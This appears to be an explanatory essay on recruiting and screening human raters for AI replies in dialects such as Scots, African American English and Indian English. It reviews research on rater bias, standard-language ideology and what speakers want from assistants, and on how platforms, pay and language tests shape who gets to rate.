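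Older raters might reject forms they use themselves, as older Scots seem to have done with "I seen him". Younger raters should be better judges of what people say now, but they may mistake an old word or construction for an error because they have never heard it. If a developer does not record raters' ages, a difference between generations will look like careless rating.

People who have left the community may judge differently from those who stayed. Zingaretti and Spelorzi discuss evidence of attrition, in which speaking a second language changes a person's first. Exposure to a closely related variety can have a similar effect. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people who grew up with American English came to use some words differently after exposure to British English. Labov found college students a poor source of evidence on local sound changes in England and America, because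 their patterns were blurred and mixed. Moving from a village to the capital may therefore be enough to change how a person uses their first variety.

Emigrants are likely to wrongly accept phrasing borrowed from the language around them and wrongly reject expressions that became common at home after they left. How serious these errors are presumably depends on how long they have been away and how often they talk to people at home.

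### Heritage speakers, partial speakers and learners

A heritage speaker grew up with a family language in a place where another language dominates. Cheng and colleagues profile "Amy", for example, who left Hong Kong for Toronto at age two. She still speaks Cantonese with her parents but does not consider herself fluent. She inherited an allegiance to Cantonese, but most of her expertise is in English.

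Linguists have often reported that heritage speakers accept sentences that other speakers reject as ungrammatical. Some may have a different grammar, and others may lack the confidence to call a sentence wrong. Either way, their approval would be weak evidence that a sentence is grammatical, and their rejection might be worth more. For stigmatized forms, by contrast, approval deserves more weight than rejection. Asking heritage speakers to choose between two replies would hide how readily they accept sentences that others reject.

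Shrinking languages often have many partial speakers. Nancy Dorian, who studied the Gaelic of fishing villages in East Sutherland, Scotland, called them semi-speakers. Their grammar differed from that of older, fluent speakers, but many understood Gaelic very well and knew how to take part in a conversation. A semi-speaker rating AI output could probably tell that a reply was rude or out of place but still miss a wrong word ending.

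Asking the community to name its speakers may not solve this, because the people it names may be its most respected members rather than its most fluent. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of a Pueblo community in which people with important religious or political roles were more likely to count as "speakers".

*Rethinking Annotation* (2022) compared language learners with three native speakers of each language on a different kind of work, standard annotation tasks such as marking the names in a text. The native speakers were the most accurate and the fastest, and they could answer some questions that learners could not. But in some languages and tasks, the native speakers agreed poorly with one another.

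These tasks mainly require understanding, so they are weak evidence of whether learners can tell what sounds natural. People learning an under-documented variety would also have few books to help them, and learners taught in a classroom might prefer the form in their lessons over the one people use at home.

### Whether linguists judge better

Training might make someone a good judge even if growing up with a variety does not. The philosopher Michael Devitt argued in 2006 that linguists are the best judges of sentences because people's judgments depend partly on their theories about language, and linguists have better theories.

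In *Are Linguists Better Subjects?* (2009), Culbertson and Gross asked 42 people to rate 73 English sentences from 1 (perfect) to 4 (terrible), then calculated how closely the ratings matched among people with similar training.

| Background | People | Average correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Linguists with research experience in syntax | 7 | 0.48 |
| Students with at least one syntax course | 17 | 0.43 |
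| Students of other areas of cognitive science | 11 | 0.50 |
| College-educated people with no cognitive science | 7 | 0.20 |

The linguists also agreed with the students who had never studied syntax (0.47) about as well as they agreed with one another, so expertise in linguistics made no detectable difference. Culbertson and Gross suspect that the last group was unfamiliar with this kind of task. Some members had rejected sentences because they could think of a better way to say the same thing or would not use a particular word. Those reasons would make sense in a preference rating, but they do not show that a sentence is impossible. Clearer instructions or a little training might have removed the difference, though the experiment did not test this.

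Culbertson and Gross acknowledge that speakers can agree with one another and still be wrong, but they find it implausible that the three more consistent groups were all wrong while the novices were right. That view is reasonable for textbook sentences in English, but less so for a stigmatized variety.

In a 2010 reply, Devitt suggested that the groups may have understood the task differently, with linguists reporting what they would say and the others reporting what they thought was grammatical. Gross and Culbertson respond in *Revisited Linguistic Intuitions* that the instructions told everyone to consider whether they would or could say the sentence. Devitt also argued that all three consistent groups might know enough to judge these sentences but would diverge on harder ones.

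Some evidence suggests that linguists judge harder sentences differently from other people, but it does not show that they judge them better. In *Naive v. expert intuitions*, Dąbrowska (2010) found that the two groups differed on questions in which the question word belongs to a later clause, such as "What did Anna say that Tom had bought?" The linguists may have been following their theories, which treat all sentences with the same structure as equally grammatical, or they may have read so many invented examples that unusual ones seemed normal. Dąbrowska concludes that linguists should not use their own intuitions to test their theories.

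This is compatible with the earlier experiment. Two groups can agree well across 73 varied sentences and still disagree about one construction.

Labov had a further reason to distrust linguists, including himself. Many had drifted away from the main local group by early adolescence, which made them what he called "lames", and then studied other varieties, which blurred their own. He considered himself a lame from Fort Lee, New Jersey, who knew only indirectly how the working-class majority there spoke. He expected most Black graduate students in linguistics to be lames too, though much closer to AAE than any white student.

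Linzen and Oseki could not replicate some published Hebrew and Japanese judgments, which is another reason for caution about relying on linguists' own judgments. Linguists are probably more useful for designing the questions, choosing the contrasts and explaining the task than for making the final judgment.

People with little schooling can still be valid judges. Culbertson and Gross cite fieldwork among the Vai people of Liberia in which literacy and schooling had little effect on people's judgments of language but did affect how they explained those judgments. A developer who requires a written reason for every rating could lose good judges.

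### Whether outsiders can judge

The hardest test of whether judging is a general skill is whether people can judge a variety they do not speak. In *Knowledge and Processing of Morphosyntactic Variation in African American Language*, Maher (2023) played recordings of African American English to 21 white Americans who mainly spoke mainstream English. The participants then read sentences and rated from 1 to 7 how likely someone who talked that way would be to say them. They did the same for mainstream English. The recordings did not contain the grammar being tested, so participants had to rely on what they already knew.

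Some sentences were possible in both AAE and mainstream English ("I was crying"), some only in AAE ("They was crying"), and some in neither ("I were crying"). Participants thought an AAE speaker was likely to say sentences like "They was crying" and a mainstream speaker was not. They also rated these sentences above ones like "I were crying", so they knew more about AAE than that it differs from the standard. But they thought even the impossible sentences were more likely to come from an AAE speaker than a mainstream one.

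In a later experiment, Maher compared 36 mainstream speakers with 27 people who spoke both varieties. Those who spoke both were better at telling real AAE from fake. The mainstream speakers rated fake patterns such as "I were crying" about as likely in AAE as sentences like "I was crying", which are very common in AAE. They seem to have expected AAE speakers to depart from the standard whenever possible.

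The people who spoke both varieties made a milder version of the same mistake. They thought fake sentences were more likely in AAE than in mainstream English, and they were more tolerant of "They speaks Spanish" than of "He were happy". Neither group rated "He going crazy right now" significantly above "The teacher going crazy right now", although AAE speakers drop "is" more often after a pronoun. This fits Bender's view that speakers cannot report such patterns when asked.

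Both groups did better on a second task, in which they wrote down recorded sentences such as "He sit(s) still for hours", where the "s" of "still" makes it impossible to hear whether the verb ends in "-s". Both groups usually wrote the standard form, but they wrote the AAE form more often when the voice was an AAE speaker's. Maher also included sentences that participants could have written in a form neither variety allows, such as "My parents keeps stuff up there", but they did so in only 4 of 756 cases.

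People may therefore accept fake AAE when they see it but almost never produce it themselves. If so, asking raters to complete or rewrite a sentence could show more of what they know than asking them to score it.

Other studies suggest that outsiders' ability depends on the feature and the task. Maher cites work by Walt Wolfram in which mainstream speakers could predict where other dialects allow the prefix in "a-hunting" but not where AAE speakers use "be" for habitual actions. In another study he cites, by Nicole Holliday and Marie Tano, participants did give low ratings to fake AAE in tweets. Many of the participants were students at selective West Coast liberal arts colleges, and they rated whether the tweets were grammatical, not whether an AAE speaker would write them.

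Maher's own comparison covers only a small part of AAE grammar and relies on people's reports of how they speak. His planned criteria left only 13 mainstream speakers, so he loosened the criteria after collecting the data. But the first experiment, with different participants, had already found the same tolerance of fake AAE.

That tolerance matters more for AI text than for ordinary speech, because a model imitating AAE speakers might write "I were crying", which real speakers do not say. An outsider could recognise "They was crying" as AAE and still accept "I were crying", and training on that person's ratings would do little to correct the error.

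## Why raters may prefer the standard variety

A rater can recognise real dialect and still mark it down. When Oh and colleagues asked Scottish speakers to compare assistant replies, one of them listed "like", "ye" and "youse" as forms that a model should not copy. Many Scots say all three, which the rater did not deny. The rater may have had a sensible view of how software should write, or may have been repeating what a teacher once said about bad English. A model trained on such ratings avoids "youse" in either case, but its users want that only in the first.

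### How a belief about language reaches a rating

The linguist Rosina Lippi-Green, whose definition Smith and colleagues quote, called standard-language ideology a "bias toward an abstracted, idealized, homogenous spoken language". In her account, powerful institutions impose this language from above and model it on writing. James Milroy (2001), in *Language Ideologies and the Consequences of Standardization*, wrote that people raised in a standard-language culture regard their views on correctness as common sense and see no need to defend them. They often apply these views to their own speech.

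The ideology condemns only some local features. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, infer from it that a writer will adapt to prestigious features such as British spelling but not to stigmatized grammar.

Suppose a rater compares two replies about a late parcel. One ends "so you don't need to ring anyone" and the other "so yous don't need to ring nobody". The instructions ask for the clearer or better written reply. A rater who believes "yous" is an error will treat it like a misspelling and pick the first reply, without disliking the dialect or its speakers. In the data, this choice looks the same as one made for clarity.

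AI-generated text may strengthen the belief that the standard variety is the proper way to communicate. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, GPT-3.5's default replies kept 78% of the distinctive features of standard American messages but only 3% of those of messages in African American English. Smith and colleagues argue that a model that always answers in the standard teaches users this belief, especially because people tend to trust automated systems too much. They present this influence as a risk and do not measure it. Raters use chatbots too, so they may reward the style they have learned to expect from one.

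### Hearing the same person twice

People also judge the person they imagine behind the words. The classic demonstration comes from Montreal, where English had more prestige than French in the 1950s. For *Evaluational Reactions to Spoken Languages* (1960), the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues recorded four bilingual men reading the same passage in French and in English. They mixed in other voices and asked students to rate each speaker's personality from his voice. The students did not know they were hearing the same men twice, so any consistent difference between a man's two ratings had to come from the language. Linguists call this a matched-guise experiment.

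English-speaking students rated the English guises more favourably on seven of 14 traits, including intelligence and dependability. French-speaking students did so on ten, and rated the French guises higher only for kindness and religiousness. The French-speaking students, who belonged to the lower-status group, had therefore absorbed the general view of their own language, and expressed it more strongly than the English-speaking students did.

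A preference pair with the same content in two varieties is a written version of this experiment. If a dialect reply makes its writer seem less intelligent, the rater may trust its facts less and label it less helpful. But Lambert's students had only speech to judge people by, while a rater can also check whether a reply answers the question. Prejudice should therefore matter most when the two replies are about equally good, because even a small bias can then decide the label.

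### Doubt about one's own speech

For *The Social Stratification of English in New York City* (1966), Labov read people two pronunciations of each of 18 words and asked which was correct and which they used themselves. He scored each person's linguistic insecurity by counting the words on which the two answers differed. Lower-middle-class speakers scored highest. They believed in a norm that they did not think they met, and Labov linked this to their habit of correcting themselves sharply in careful speech. He also found that New Yorkers who often used a stigmatized pronunciation in casual talk were especially quick to penalize it in others.

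The same person can give different answers to "Which is correct?" and "Which would you say?" If a developer asks only which reply is better, the rater has to choose which of these questions to answer, and a speaker who is insecure about how they speak will probably answer the one about correctness.

Some speakers instead claim to use less standard speech than they do. In *Sex, Covert Prestige and Linguistic Change in the Urban British English of Norwich* (1972), Peter Trudgill compared what people said about their pronunciation with recordings of it. For the vowel in words such as "ear", about two thirds of the women claimed a more standard pronunciation than they used, while about half of the men claimed a less standard one. Trudgill concluded that working-class speech had covert prestige. Few people would praise it openly, but many men associated it with toughness and local loyalty, qualities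 they wanted for themselves. The standard has overt prestige, which people acknowledge when asked.

Covert prestige could lead a rater to favour broad dialect, particularly if the project is presented as a defence of the local variety. It is a weaker explanation for ratings of an assistant's replies, because the Norwich men were describing their own speech, and a man who is proud to sound local may still want his bank to write to him in standard English. Both studies also concern pronunciation, which most writing does not show.

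### Outsiders and offensive language

Raters who do not know a variety at all may mark it as offensive more often. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Maarten Sap and colleagues, 2019) examined tweets that paid raters had labeled for earlier research. The raters were more likely to label a tweet toxic if it had markers of AAE. Classifiers trained on these labels learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to call tweets by African Americans offensive.

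In an experiment, Sap's team told some raters that a tweet was probably in AAE or that its author was probably Black. These raters were less likely to call the tweet offensive than raters who saw only the text. So part of the problem was missing context, which better instructions could supply. A word that would be an insult from a stranger may be ordinary between friends, and raters can't tell which it is from the text alone.

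Instructions are unlikely to remove this preference entirely. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), by Sap and another group of colleagues, asked raters about their politics and their beliefs about race. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Unfamiliarity with the dialect does not easily explain the second result.

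Later research suggests that vocabulary accounts for much of the original result. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias Toward African American English*, Camille Harris and colleagues (2022) found that removing profanity cut the share of AAE tweets that classifiers labelled hateful, abusive or offensive by roughly 20 to 30%. The pattern was similar whichever feature of AAE grammar the tweets contained. The early figures are therefore weak evidence that raters punish AAE grammar as such, and better evidence that they misread words whose force depends on the speaker.

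Ratings from Black Americans point the same way. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 228 Black Americans to judge passages without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one (*My LLM might Mimic AAE*). Participants rated whether they would be offended if a chatbot produced the passage, on a scale from -2 to 2, with negative scores meaning disagreement. Real AAE passages averaged -0.78 for interviews and -0.96 for tweets, while public radio interviews averaged -1.48. Topic may explain some of that gap, since people discuss things on Twitter that they would not discuss on public radio.

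Outsiders' bias is simple to deal with, because a developer who wants to know whether AAE users will find a reply offensive can ask AAE users. A preference for the standard variety is harder to remove by recruiting insiders because, as the Montreal experiment shows, they may share it.

### Does the standard simply suit an assistant?

Speakers may also prefer standard replies because they feel that a standard register suits an assistant. On this view, a rater who rejects "youse" from an assistant knows the variety well, including when its speakers avoid such forms.

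The strongest evidence for this view is that raters in the study by Oh and colleagues preferred replies with fewer dialect features. They did so in about 81% of pairs on average, across six varieties with 100 pairs each.

| Variety | Restrained reply much better | Somewhat better | About equal | Fuller dialect reply better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 68% | 31% | 0% | 1% |
| Nigerian | 68% | 23% | 1% | 8% |
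| Philippine | 42% | 46% | 7% | 5% |
| Australian | 35% | 45% | 19% | 1% |
| Scottish | 9% | 65% | 22% | 4% |
| Indian | 15% | 38% | 41% | 6% |

Preferences differed widely between groups of raters. Indian raters saw no real difference in 41% of pairs, and Scottish raters had a preference in most pairs but seldom a strong one. Both replies in a pair kept local words and spellings, so neither was in standard American English, and the restrained version could keep some local grammar. An Australian example included advice to a traveller to look for "chockers car parks", meaning full ones. The raters were choosing between two amounts of dialect, so their answers do not show that they wanted no dialect.

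The raters' comments support both explanations. One Irish rater objected to the register of the fuller version, calling it too colloquial. An Indian rater praised a restrained reply as an excellent example of the dialect and as "grammatically correct". "Grammatically correct" sounds like a judgment based on school rules, but it could also mean correct by the rules of Indian English.

The instructions may have influenced the answers. Oh and colleagues describe this comparison as a repeat of an earlier one, in which they told raters that users may speak in nonstandard ways but "the model generally should not". If the raters saw that sentence again, their preference for the standard variety partly reflects the instructions. In their guidelines for the linguists who chose the features for the restrained version, the researchers also wrote that a model should understand ways of speaking that are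 not necessarily "proper" but should itself respond in a grammatically correct manner. This instruction is close to a definition of standard-language ideology.

The fuller replies may also have been poor dialect. The Australian one recommended roadside restaurants as "your most best bet" and addressed a lone traveller as "youse", which is usually plural. A speaker could reject this out of respect for the dialect. Stigma, a sense of register and a bad imitation can therefore all produce the same vote.

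### When imitation is the problem

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* reports how speakers of ten varieties of English rated 879 replies, some of which imitated the user's variety. When GPT-3.5 imitated the variety, ratings for stereotyping rose by 9% and ratings for how well the model understood the message fell by 6%. GPT-4's imitations were rated better for understanding, but 18% higher for stereotyping than GPT-3.5's.

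Imitating a speaker's variety did not make GPT-3.5's replies seem significantly more demeaning. Speakers of the eight less prestigious varieties already rated its ordinary replies as 25% more demeaning than speakers of standard American and British English did, but also as about 10% more respectful. The researchers suggest that speakers may take a reply in the standard variety as a sign of respect, which would give them another reason to prefer it.

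Stigma cannot fully explain the dislike of imitation, because speakers of the two standard varieties, which are not stigmatized, disliked it as well. Their ratings for stereotyping were 39% higher for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, compared with a 14% increase for the other eight varieties, although they started from a lower level. They seem to have objected to a machine imitating the way they speak. A Singaporean rater who called "super exaggerated Singlish" slightly cringeworthy was probably objecting to the same thing.

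These models are old, and how well a model imitates depends on how developers prompt it. Sandoval and colleagues gave three models examples of real African American English (AAE) and asked them to continue interviews and tweets. On average, Black American annotators found the results about as authentic as the human originals and mostly neither mocking nor offensive, though they rated Llama 3's continuations of tweets as slightly mocking. If models can imitate AAE well, developers can ask whether its speakers want them to.

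### What speakers say they want

Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans, most of whom had attended college, which variety a model should use in each of seven situations. Participants could choose always mainstream English, always African American English, detecting and matching the user's variety, or letting the user switch. They could also state no preference as long as the system worked. Most chose either mainstream English or the option to switch. They leaned towards mainstream English for completing emails and were more willing to let a model match their variety in text messages.

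This pattern fits a sense of register, since the answers changed with the situation, but it does not rule out stigma. Sandoval and colleagues point out that employers and schools have long penalised AAE, so formal situations are also where using it has harmed people most.

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that separates the explanations a little better because it includes two groups. The participants were 498 AAE speakers and 487 users of queer slang, the in-group vocabulary of many LGBTQ+ Americans. Each participant watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. Two simulated assistants offered suggestions, one in standard English and one in the participant's own variety, and participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

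The AAE speakers trusted the standard assistant more, found it more satisfying and less frustrating, and accepted its suggestions slightly more often. These differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation or less. When asked directly which assistant they preferred, they favoured the standard one more clearly (0.44 standard deviations). The users of queer slang had no overall preference and trusted the two assistants equally. They found the standard one less frustrating but felt more of a human presence in the other.

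If standard English simply suited the task better, both groups should have preferred it, because slang is at least as out of place in a factual quiz as AAE. Something more specific to AAE must have mattered. Stigma is an obvious candidate, and one participant said the AAE assistant sounded as if it didn't "know how to speak proper English". But others found it unnatural, and one disliked the idea of AI using AAE, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. That last objection seems to reflect a fear of mockery rather than shame about the variety, even if the same history lies behind both.

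The quality of the AAE is uncertain too. GPT-4 translated the suggestions, and the researchers kept phrases that at least four of five checkers identified as AAE, but exaggerated AAE could also pass that test. Basoah and colleagues tagged only 1.6% of the AAE speakers' comments as calling the AAE assistant improper, while 15.6% described the standard one as easy to understand and 11.6% mentioned its formality. Most participants did not explain their choice in terms of stigma, but it may have played a larger role than their comments indicate, because people do not always know or admit why they prefer something.

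The medium also seems to matter. Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, had AAE speakers evaluate chatbot conversations on topics such as shopping, health and education. Text chatbots that used AAE often scored below the one that used the standard variety. When the researchers turned the replies into speech, participants favoured chatbots with an African American voice and light use of AAE. If stigma alone drove the ratings, a Black voice should have lowered them, since listeners discriminate against accents too.

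A simpler explanation is spelling. In the versions with the strongest dialect, the models changed spellings to suggest pronunciation more than three times per turn. Few people write to each other that way, and these spellings, which are unnecessary in speech, can look like a caricature on a screen.

*What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages, mostly in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. Of these, 71% thought a voice assistant that understood their dialect would be useful, but only 48% thought the same of one that answered in it. For text chatbots, the figures were 52% and 34%.

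Some respondents said they did not trust a machine to get their dialect right. Sixty-five percent opposed a standard spelling for it, and some objected to spellcheckers because they wanted their writing to reflect exactly how people speak where they live. These people valued their dialect highly, so they did not want software to produce an average version of it.

In Switzerland, dialect has high prestige and people reserve Standard German largely for writing. If shame explained the reluctance, Swiss speakers should have been keener than Germans and Austrians on assistants that answer in dialect. They were keener on assistants that understand dialect (87% in favour) and on software that transcribes dialect speech, but Blaschke and colleagues report no significant difference for assistants that answer in it. The survey had only 46 Swiss respondents, so it could easily have missed a difference.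 Still, the result favours the view that people can regard a variety highly and still consider it suitable for only some uses.

These studies make it unlikely that stigma explains most of the preference for standard replies everywhere, though it probably explains some of the preference for AAE. They can't show how much, because none compared well-written dialect with well-written standard text while also measuring each rater's attitudes.

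### Should anyone discount these preferences?

A much better study might find that most speakers of a stigmatized variety want replies in the standard variety, and that many of them want this because they learned to look down on their own speech. A developer would still have to decide whether to follow that preference.

One argument for discounting raters' preference for the standard variety comes from philosophy. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described how people adjust their desires to what they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. Martha Nussbaum and other philosophers have argued that people's contentment in unjust conditions is poor evidence that the conditions are acceptable. A person who has heard since childhood that their family speaks badly may sincerely prefer an assistant that speaks differently. If the developer treats this as a free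 choice, it uses a result of past discrimination to justify a product that continues the discrimination. Smith and colleagues add that the next generation of users will then learn from the product that their families speak badly.

Discounting raters' preference for the standard variety is open to the charge of paternalism, since the person deciding which preferences to discount is usually an educated professional who writes the standard with ease. Lisa Delpit made a similar complaint about American schools in *The Silenced Dialogue* (1988). Progressive white teachers wanted to protect Black children's own ways of speaking, while many Black parents wanted schools to teach the standard English their children would need. Delpit thought children should keep their home language, but she objected to teachers who already had access to power deciding that other people's children didn't need to learn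 the codes of power.

One reply is that switching to the standard harms people in ways they may overlook. April Baker-Bell argues in *Linguistic Justice* (2020) that telling Black students to switch for their own good leaves racism in place and teaches them that their language is the problem. She criticizes schools and employers more than the students, and her argument does not imply that a developer should give a Black user AAE against that user's wishes.

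Separating what raters believe about the variety from what they want makes the dispute easier to resolve. A rater who says "This sentence is bad grammar" is making a claim about the variety, which can be false. If recordings show that speakers regularly use the construction, a developer can set the claim aside without disrespecting anyone, just as an editor can correct a mistaken date. But a rater who says "I want my assistant to write standard English" is stating a preference, and they are the authority on what they want, even if stigma helped to form that preference.

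A preference for the standard variety can still be reasonable if it comes from stigma. Someone whose employer would look down on AAE has good reason to want standard English when software completes a work email. The employer is being unjust, and ignoring the worker's preference would only add to the harm. The case for discounting the preference is stronger when the person risks nothing, as in a private chat about dinner, and when their stated reason is a false belief about grammar.

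Asking raters again is better than overruling their preference for the standard variety. A developer could show the same people well-written dialect, let them hear it spoken, or give them a week with both versions, and see whether they still prefer the standard. Preferences for dialect should be tested too. In the survey by Blaschke and colleagues, people active in preserving their dialect were more enthusiastic about chatbots and assistants that answer in it, and their preference also has a social history. A developer who discounts the wish for standard replies as a product of stigma, but accepts the activists' wish at face value, is favoring one group's preference over the other's.

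Letting each user choose a variety avoids much of the problem. Painter and colleagues take this view, arguing that not every speaker needs replies in their own variety but all should have the option. Critics of the ideology have a point when they say that an option alone changes little, since the standard would presumably remain the default and many users never change a setting. Still, user choice has a clear advantage over a single trained preference, because raters who want standard replies no longer decide for speakers who want something else.

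### More dialectal or better?

The two kinds of question in these studies call for different judges. Painter and colleagues told their annotators to pick the reply that "sounds more dialectal", meaning closer to how a speaker of the variety might naturally respond. Oh and colleagues asked which reply was better as a model's reply. Both studies covered Indian English. Painter's annotators picked a dialect-trained model over an ordinary one in 84% of the judgments where they had a view, while Oh's raters preferred the reply with more dialect in only 6% of pairs. The texts differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they do not contradict each other, because recognising a dialect is a different task from choosing how an assistant should reply.

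Developers would go wrong if they confused how dialectal a reply is with how much raters like it. One of Painter's dialect-trained models wrote "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating", and another said that some advice fitted "me core values". Annotators might well call these replies more dialectal, and an assistant trained on those judgments would produce more of the kind of sentence Oh's raters disliked. A developer who treated the preferences of Oh's raters as evidence of how people talk would wrongly conclude that Irish people hardly ever say "ye".

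Even a question about dialect can reward exaggeration if it asks which reply is more dialectal. Sandoval and colleagues' annotators rated GPT-4o mini's continuations of AAE interviews as containing far more AAE features (1.18) than what the interviewees had said (0.18). For tweets, they agreed that the model's text sounded like a Black American and on average disagreed that the real text did. Asked to choose the more dialectal reply, they would probably have picked the model's over those of actual speakers, so it is safer to ask, "Would someone from here say this?"

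The best people to ask are those from the exact place where the dialect is spoken. For *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026), 76 dialect speakers rated AI-generated Bavarian. Those from Upper Bavaria, where the author comes from, gave higher ratings than those from Lower Bavaria. As with "div" in Scotland, a sentence can be good dialect in one place and sound odd in the next.

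Someone with this kind of local knowledge is not necessarily typical of the people who will use the assistant. The people who know a dialect best may be teachers, performers or campaigners for it, and the German survey suggests that such people want more dialect from software than their neighbours do. If a developer asks them which reply is better, their answers may reflect what campaigners want. A broad sample of intended users should answer that question, including people who speak the variety imperfectly or have mixed feelings about it. They need to know whether the assistant is helping with a job application or chatting about football.

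Some people will qualify to judge both whether a response matches how their community speaks and whether a chatbot should speak that way, but they should answer the two questions separately. A rater can then record "yes, we say that" before "no, I don't want it from a chatbot." If the form asks only which response is better, the rater's objection to a chatbot using the dialect will be counted as a rejection of the dialect itself.

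## How AI developers recruit and screen raters

Even a well-designed rating form reaches only the people a developer recruits. Applicants usually need an account on a work platform or a contact in the right organisation. They must also accept the pay, live in an eligible country and be able to read the instructions. Many projects also ask for a degree, set a language test, or compare applicants' answers with the developer's own. Most of these requirements have a sensible purpose, but people who mainly speak a dialect probably fail them more often than those who mainly speak the standard variety.

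### Platforms and pay

People who have never worked online are unlikely to hear about most rating jobs. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) hired two native speakers per language on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to correct machine translations of prompts that test the safety of AI models in seven African languages. It screened them for fluency and experience in translation or annotation. That experience is usually with a standard variety, since few clients pay for translation into anything else.

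The translators earned $0.50 per prompt, so those who took longer over the wording made less per hour. Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) also paid by the task for *DialectGen*. They hired 17 speakers of five varieties of English on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for very short online jobs, to check prompts containing dialect words such as "brinjal", Indian English for eggplant. They estimated that each task would take 12 seconds, which works out at $15 an hour. In that time, an annotator had to decide whether the sentence made sense in the dialect, whether it matched a sentence in standard American English, and whether it was ambiguous. Annotators who took longer to recall how people around them use a word would have earned less per hour.

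Higher pay attracts people who would otherwise ignore such work. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a collection of African speech that mixes languages, recruited transcribers on African crowdsourcing platforms at $10 to $50 an hour, above local rates. But higher pay also gives applicants a reason to overstate how well they know a variety.

Some projects avoid the commercial platforms. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of online abuse against women, found its annotators through civil-society groups in Jordan, Kenya, Benin and Nigeria and paid them through those groups. This approach can reach people with no freelance account, but only if they belong to one of these groups or know someone who does.

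In *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, Küpers (2026) plans to have volunteers rate translations into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, the two dialects of Oshiwambo with a standard written form. About half of Namibian households speak Oshiwambo, a cluster of eight dialects. Five to ten volunteers from a pool of about 40 speakers who already support his AI project will rate each translation.

Küpers admits that these volunteers selected themselves. He will hide which system wrote each translation so that raters cannot favour one they like, but this does not bring in people who cannot afford to work unpaid or who dislike the idea of AI writing Oshiwambo.

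### Country

Many projects use a rater's country as a stand-in for their language variety. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, collected ratings of AI replies in 47 language varieties for Meta. Their contractor checked applicants' identity and location and, where possible, recruited where the language is the common one. This should exclude many emigrants, but it doesn't distinguish a villager from someone who left the village for the capital at 18.

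For most of the 47 varieties this hardly matters, because they are national standards such as Danish or British English. Egyptian Arabic in Roman letters is one exception. An address in Egypt does not show whether a rater speaks Cairene or Sa'idi Arabic.

Oh and colleagues also defined dialects by country, but they sought annotators from different backgrounds within each one. Their three Nigerian annotators had Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa backgrounds, and the three for Philippine English had Cebuano, Ilocano and Tagalog backgrounds. They recruited three people each for Irish, Scottish and Indian English as well. Not all were linguists, and for some dialects an annotation company supplied local people who had done similar work. American, British, Canadian and Australian English each had a single linguist who specialised in writing for language models.

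Oh and colleagues told annotators to set aside their own habits and judge how people in their country generally speak. They reasonably wanted to stop one person's habits from standing for a whole nation, but people can often report their own speech well and are less accurate about how others in their country speak. Speakers in Caithness were wrong even about a nearby town, and a Yoruba speaker in Lagos may know still less about the English of Hausa speakers 800 kilometres away.

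In 82.1% of cases, the three annotators agreed on whether a feature existed, and a majority vote settled the rest. If a feature were common only among Hausa speakers, the other two Nigerian annotators could honestly judge it absent from Nigerian English and outvote the Hausa speaker.

Annotators recruited under a broad regional label may come from very few places. *ALTO*'s three annotators for Levantine Arabic came from Jordan and Lebanon, with nobody from Syria. Its two annotators for "African French" came from Benin and Nigeria, and few Nigerians speak French. Knowledge of online abuse mattered more than dialect for that task, so the choice of annotators may have done little harm, but the same two French annotators would be a poor choice for judging what sounds natural in Dakar.

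### Literacy and schooling

Most rating jobs consist of reading. Someone can speak a dialect every day without ever having read a page of it, especially if it has no settled spelling. The Scots Syntax Atlas avoided this problem by having fieldworkers read the sentences aloud.

Applicants often have to read English as well as the language they will rate. Whitehouse and colleagues gave all their annotators practice tests with English examples, so someone applying to rate Nepali or Gujarati had to understand English well enough to grade it. *The Shape of Power* (2026), a study of social power in film dialogue, explicitly required competence in reading and writing English, along with a bachelor's degree. It recruited two native speakers per language on Prolific, a platform for research participants. Candidates then completed two hours of training and two qualification tasks.

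Those conditions make sense for a complicated labelling scheme written in English. They would be hard to defend for judging whether a sentence sounds natural, because they exclude everyone who speaks only the local language, the people who have had the least contact with English phrasing.

Annotators often have degrees even where projects do not list them as a requirement. All the annotators Akinode and colleagues hired had one, as did all those described in *ALTO*. The Scots Syntax Atlas usually chose people without a degree, so its ideal participant might not qualify to rate a model's Scots.

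The fieldwork among the Vai suggests that schooling need not spoil a person's judgment, but it can bias how they treat forms that schools correct. *AfriSwitch* used college-educated transcribers aged 18 to 35 and acknowledges that this may have biased how they handled informal speech and non-standard spelling. A transcriber who learned that a word is a mistake may correct it while typing, so the transcript no longer shows what the speaker said.

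### Language tests

Testing applicants on standard grammar or writing is the most direct way to exclude dialect speakers. Early chatbot projects differed in their use of such tests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI set no separate grammar test, but it graded replies that applicants wrote.

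*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of open chat models, says prospective raters took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. They needed 90% on the first part to go on to the others.

This screening was a reasonable way to find people who could write good examples for a model meant to write standard English. Many speakers of African American English (AAE) would pass because they also write standard English easily. Those who use AAE for nearly everything would pass less often, though a developer would most want their judgment of AAE.

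Screening applicants with a test of standard grammar can sharply reduce the share of raters who mainly use a dialect. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to rate text in a dialect, and 300 of them mainly use it. If 40% of these 300 pass the test, compared with 80% of the other 700, the remaining pool has 120 people who mainly use the dialect and 560 who do not. The dialect group's share falls from 30% to 17.6%.

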